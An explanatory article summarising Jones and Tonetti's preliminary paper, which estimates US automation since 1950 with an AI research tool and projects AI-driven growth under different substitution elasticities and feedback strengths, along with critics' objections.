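All of these thresholds depend on how much work machines already do and how fast they are taking over the rest. Early estimates of AI's effect on growth took a shortcut, multiplying the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving in those tasks. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% in tasks that make up 5% of the economy, TFP would rise by a total of 0.75%. According to Jones and Tonetti, the estimate in Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) amounts to less than 0.1 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of its inputs in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024) and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Roughly tripling both inputs would produce a gap of this size, because the estimate is their product.

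Jones and Tonetti measure automation of every kind in the United States since 1950 and use the results to project growth. The figures below come from version 0.4 of their paper (March 2026) unless another date appears. They label the paper preliminary, and some figures have changed considerably between drafts.

### Estimating β with a language model

No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches and summarises sources. For each sector, the tool listed 100 to 150 tasks that were essential in 1950 and still are, and that people could in principle do. For car making, these include assembling engines, installing windshields and managing the factory. The tool then estimated how far machines had taken over each task at points about ten years apart. The automated share β is the simple average of these estimates across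 tasks.

The estimated automated share β for US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The human share therefore fell from 67% to 19% in 73 years, which gives an automation rate x of about 1.7% a year. Across sectors, x ranges from 1.6% in retail to 4.2% in computers and electronics.

These estimates have no error margins yet. They also depend on how finely the list divides the work, since counting factory management as ten tasks instead of one would change β. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

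### Why the gains come after the switch

A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. If automation proceeds smoothly, the two cost the same on the day of the switch, so the switch itself adds nothing to TFP. The gain comes later, as machines improve faster than people. Suppose a task costs $100 by either method at the switch, and machines then improve 3.6% a year faster than people. After 20 years, at unchanged wages and machine rents, work that would cost $100 by hand costs about $49 by machine.

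In the model,

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × machine advantage.

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at given tasks, plus any progress from other sources. The machine advantage is the rate at which machines improve minus the rate at which people do. Its effect is proportional to the capital share, because that is machines' share of costs.

Jones and Tonetti infer both terms from the automation rate, x. As in Aghion and colleagues' model, automation raises labour's effective productivity by x/(1 − σ) a year, which is 2.4% at x = 1.7% and σ = 0.3. In the data it rises by only 2.3% a year, which leaves a baseline of −0.1%. To account for TFP growth of 1.2% a year with a capital share averaging 35%, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

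The official data already subtract gains from education, which makes a baseline near zero more plausible. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better today's college graduates are at inverting matrices without a computer than graduates were in 1950, and answer "probably not much".

The 3.6 points are a minimum if the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti have not tested this assumption directly. They defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

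### Freezing automation in 1950

The share of past growth that automation caused could therefore be zero or very large, depending on whether later improvements in the machines count. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms. Apple and Google contributed little in their first year and a great deal afterwards.

To count the later improvements, they calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. Because of the Baumol effect, the capital share would have fallen to almost zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42%, so better machines would have mattered less and less. TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage points a year lower, a reduction of 87%. Over the whole period, TFP would have risen by about 12% instead of 140%.

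The losses are smaller in individual sectors, ranging from 20% of TFP growth in computers to 57% in motor vehicles. One reason is that the freeze begins in 1987 in most of them, so losses have less time to build up. In the computer sector, progress from other sources was also very fast.

The calculation assumes that machines and people would have improved at the same rates without further automation. But researchers would probably have redirected their efforts, perhaps towards helping people do the remaining tasks, so the true loss could have been smaller. The result is also sensitive to σ and x.

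| Assumption | Baseline, % a year | Machine advantage, points a year | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, x halved | 1.1 | 0.1 | Not reported |

A loss of 134% means TFP would have fallen. That requires people's skills or other sources of productivity to have deteriorated by 0.9% a year for seven decades, which is hard to believe. Either σ is below 0.5 or the estimate of x is too high.

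The last row is the most damaging because if x is half as large, the baseline accounts for nearly all TFP growth, and the data no longer show that automation contributed much. Halving x corresponds to a β of 64% in 2023 instead of 81%. An error of that size seems plausible when a language model judges a hundred or so tasks.

### How strong are the weak links?

The choice of σ = 0.3 rests partly on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. A meta-analysis by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues (2022) supports an average of 0.3, Alwyn Young (2025) finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021) find 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates include the effect of switching tasks between people and machines, which makes it easier to substitute capital for labour than one task for another. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat these estimates as upper limits for σ.

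The other evidence is the income that computers earn for their owners. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% of total income in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers have spread almost everywhere. Jones (2025) gave lower figures in the talk *AI and Economic Growth*, a fall from 3% to 2% of GDP, but the same explanation, that prices fell faster than quantities rose. A σ below 1 predicts this pattern, but the pattern does not show that σ is 0.3. The share of spending on equipment as a whole has been steady, which seemed to support σ = 1 in the simplified Zeira model, but it also fits a lower σ if new uses for machines offset their falling prices.

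The value matters because it limits what rapid progress in some tasks can do for the whole economy. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a fraction s of spending. Output then rises by the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

When σ = 0.5, the reciprocal of output is a sum over tasks. If the tasks that contribute a fraction s of that sum become infinitely productive, their contribution falls to zero. The sum then shrinks to 1 − s of its former size, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

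Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti use one third of GDP for cognitive work, which is half of what labour earns. The table also shows the result if the share is one half.

| σ | Software, s = 2% | Cognitive work, s = 1/3 | Cognitive work, s = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | +19% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | +35% |
| 0.5 | +2.0% | +50% | +100% |
| 0.75 | +6.2% | +238% | +700% |
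| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

In his talks, Jones says that infinite software would make the country just 2% richer, which corresponds to σ = 0.5. He seems to use a lower value in his more recent work. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a calculation from Jones's latest article in which replacing all cognitive labour, assumed to be 50% of inputs, raises GDP by 19%. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2.

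The formula probably understates the gains from AI, for two reasons. It covers only the tasks that software does now, not the ones it could take over from people. It also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so the displaced workers do nothing. Suppose instead that every cognitive worker moved to manual tasks and did them as well as the people already there. With the stock of machines unchanged and σ = 0.3, output would then rise by 48% instead of 19%. (Benjamin Jones's formula for research gives larger speedups than this one because it moves the freed-up budget to the remaining tasks.)

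### Two projections

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti model automation and research as reinforcing each other. The economy spends a fixed share of output on research, and the resulting ideas improve machines much more than people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and therefore research spending. Research uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, so a single β describes both. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3 and φ to −2.

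Two simulations of the model differ in how fast machines improve. In the first, machines keep their historical advantage of 3.6 points a year. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer sector, with an advantage of 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and output becomes infinite around 2060. The second simulation starts in 2020, when the economy was not yet on such a path, so these dates would be later if the faster improvement began today.

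Each version has three possible endings:

- **Machines eventually do every task.** The capital share reaches 100% and growth explodes. On past patterns this takes about two centuries, according to Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti in February.
- **People always do 3% of tasks.** The capital share falls to zero and growth slows to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.
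- **The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.** The capital share settles at a little over a third, and growth depends on the strength of the feedback between automation and ideas.

If past patterns continue, the three endings will be indistinguishable for the next 75 years. The near-term projection is therefore more robust, but growth in the coming decades would not indicate which ending lies ahead.

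Jones and Tonetti measure the feedback in the last case with Φ. If the economy becomes 1% larger, it can pay for more research, and the resulting ideas and automation eventually raise income per person by Φ%. That makes the economy larger again, which adds Φ² %, and so on. With the population growing at the rate n, long-run growth per person is

n(Φ + Φ² + Φ³ + …) = nΦ/(1 − Φ).

When Φ is 1 or more, the series has no finite sum, and growth explodes if the population is growing. Based on past patterns, Φ is 0.95, so the series adds up to 19, and population growth of 1% a year eventually produces income growth of 19% a year. The economy takes centuries to reach that rate, because each round of feedback is slow and nearly as large as the one before. If all machines improve like computers, Φ is 2.06. A simple equation with that much feedback and initial growth of 4.2% reaches infinity in 23 years.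 The full simulation takes about 40 years, because people still do some essential tasks for most of that time.

The 19% long-run growth rate is not a reliable forecast, because small changes in Φ change it greatly. It would be 9% at a Φ of 0.90 and 49% at 0.98. The Φ of 0.95 also assumes that the capital share settles at 36%, but the paper's formula and parameters give 41%. That would raise Φ to about 1.13, and growth would explode even if past patterns continued. In the January draft, the feedback was above the threshold and growth still accelerated slowly, so whether the feedback passes the threshold is a poor guide to growth this century.

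Other results have also moved. The last column below comes from slides that Jones presented in May.

| Result | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine advantage in all sectors, points a year | At least 5 | At least 3 | Not given |
| TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | Essentially all | 87% | Not given |
| Income above trend in 2060, on past patterns | 19% | 13% | 15% |
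| Growth in 2040, if all machines improve like computers | No such case | 9.6% | 13.0% |

### Objections to the projections

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts much faster growth, at least 30% by 2040. The blogger expects robots to do general-purpose work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade. The projection based on past patterns implies the 2040s or later, and the blogger thinks this difference explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth. Jones and Tonetti list work that people seem likely to keep doing for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires.

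To cut the human share of tasks from 19% in 2023 to 1% in 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year. Historically, they have taken over less than 2% a year. As an example of slow automation, Jones cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. But one slow technology does not prove that general-purpose robots will spread slowly, and if they arrive by 2030, the model implies very fast growth.

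Bayesian Investor attributes most of the slow growth in the projections to σ, and adds that its value will cease to matter once people are no longer the weak links. Jones and Tonetti's approximation for Φ helps to check the first point:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ))/3%,

where 0.5% is the rate at which people improve and 3% is the initial growth of total output. With x at 1.7%, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts Φ from about 1 to 1.3. Keeping σ at 0.3 and raising x to 4% lifts it to about 2. Both assumptions matter a great deal. The second point goes too far, because a low σ makes any slow-improving task a weak link, whoever does it. Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and Conversable Economist notes that AI cannot create land or natural resources.

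Coey (2026) questions the structure of the January version of the model in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In that version, new ideas improve machines at every task by the same proportion, but firms have strong incentives to direct research at the bottlenecks. The model also has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular. Davidson and colleagues model this effect separately, which is partly why their threshold for an explosion is as low as 13%, though they set σ = 1.

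Coey also doubts that parameters estimated from the past will still hold with AI, because AI may help scientists find and combine earlier results. If that raised φ from −2 to −1, Φ would go from 0.95 to about 1.4. The March draft addresses part of this criticism by adding the case in which all machines improve like computers, but it leaves φ unchanged.

Two further suggestions concern labour. Coey proposes adding digital workers, whose number can grow much faster than the population. The model already treats an AI that does a task alone as capital, so adding digital workers would change the results only if they accumulated faster than other machines or could do tasks that other machines cannot. The other suggestion is that people and machines may do the bottleneck tasks together. In Jones and Tonetti's model, better computers do not make people better at the tasks they still do. If AI did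 help people with those tasks, their productivity at them would rise faster. If 3% of tasks stayed human forever, long-run growth would equal the rate at which people got better at them, so raising that rate from 0.5% to 2% a year would be enough to sustain today's growth.
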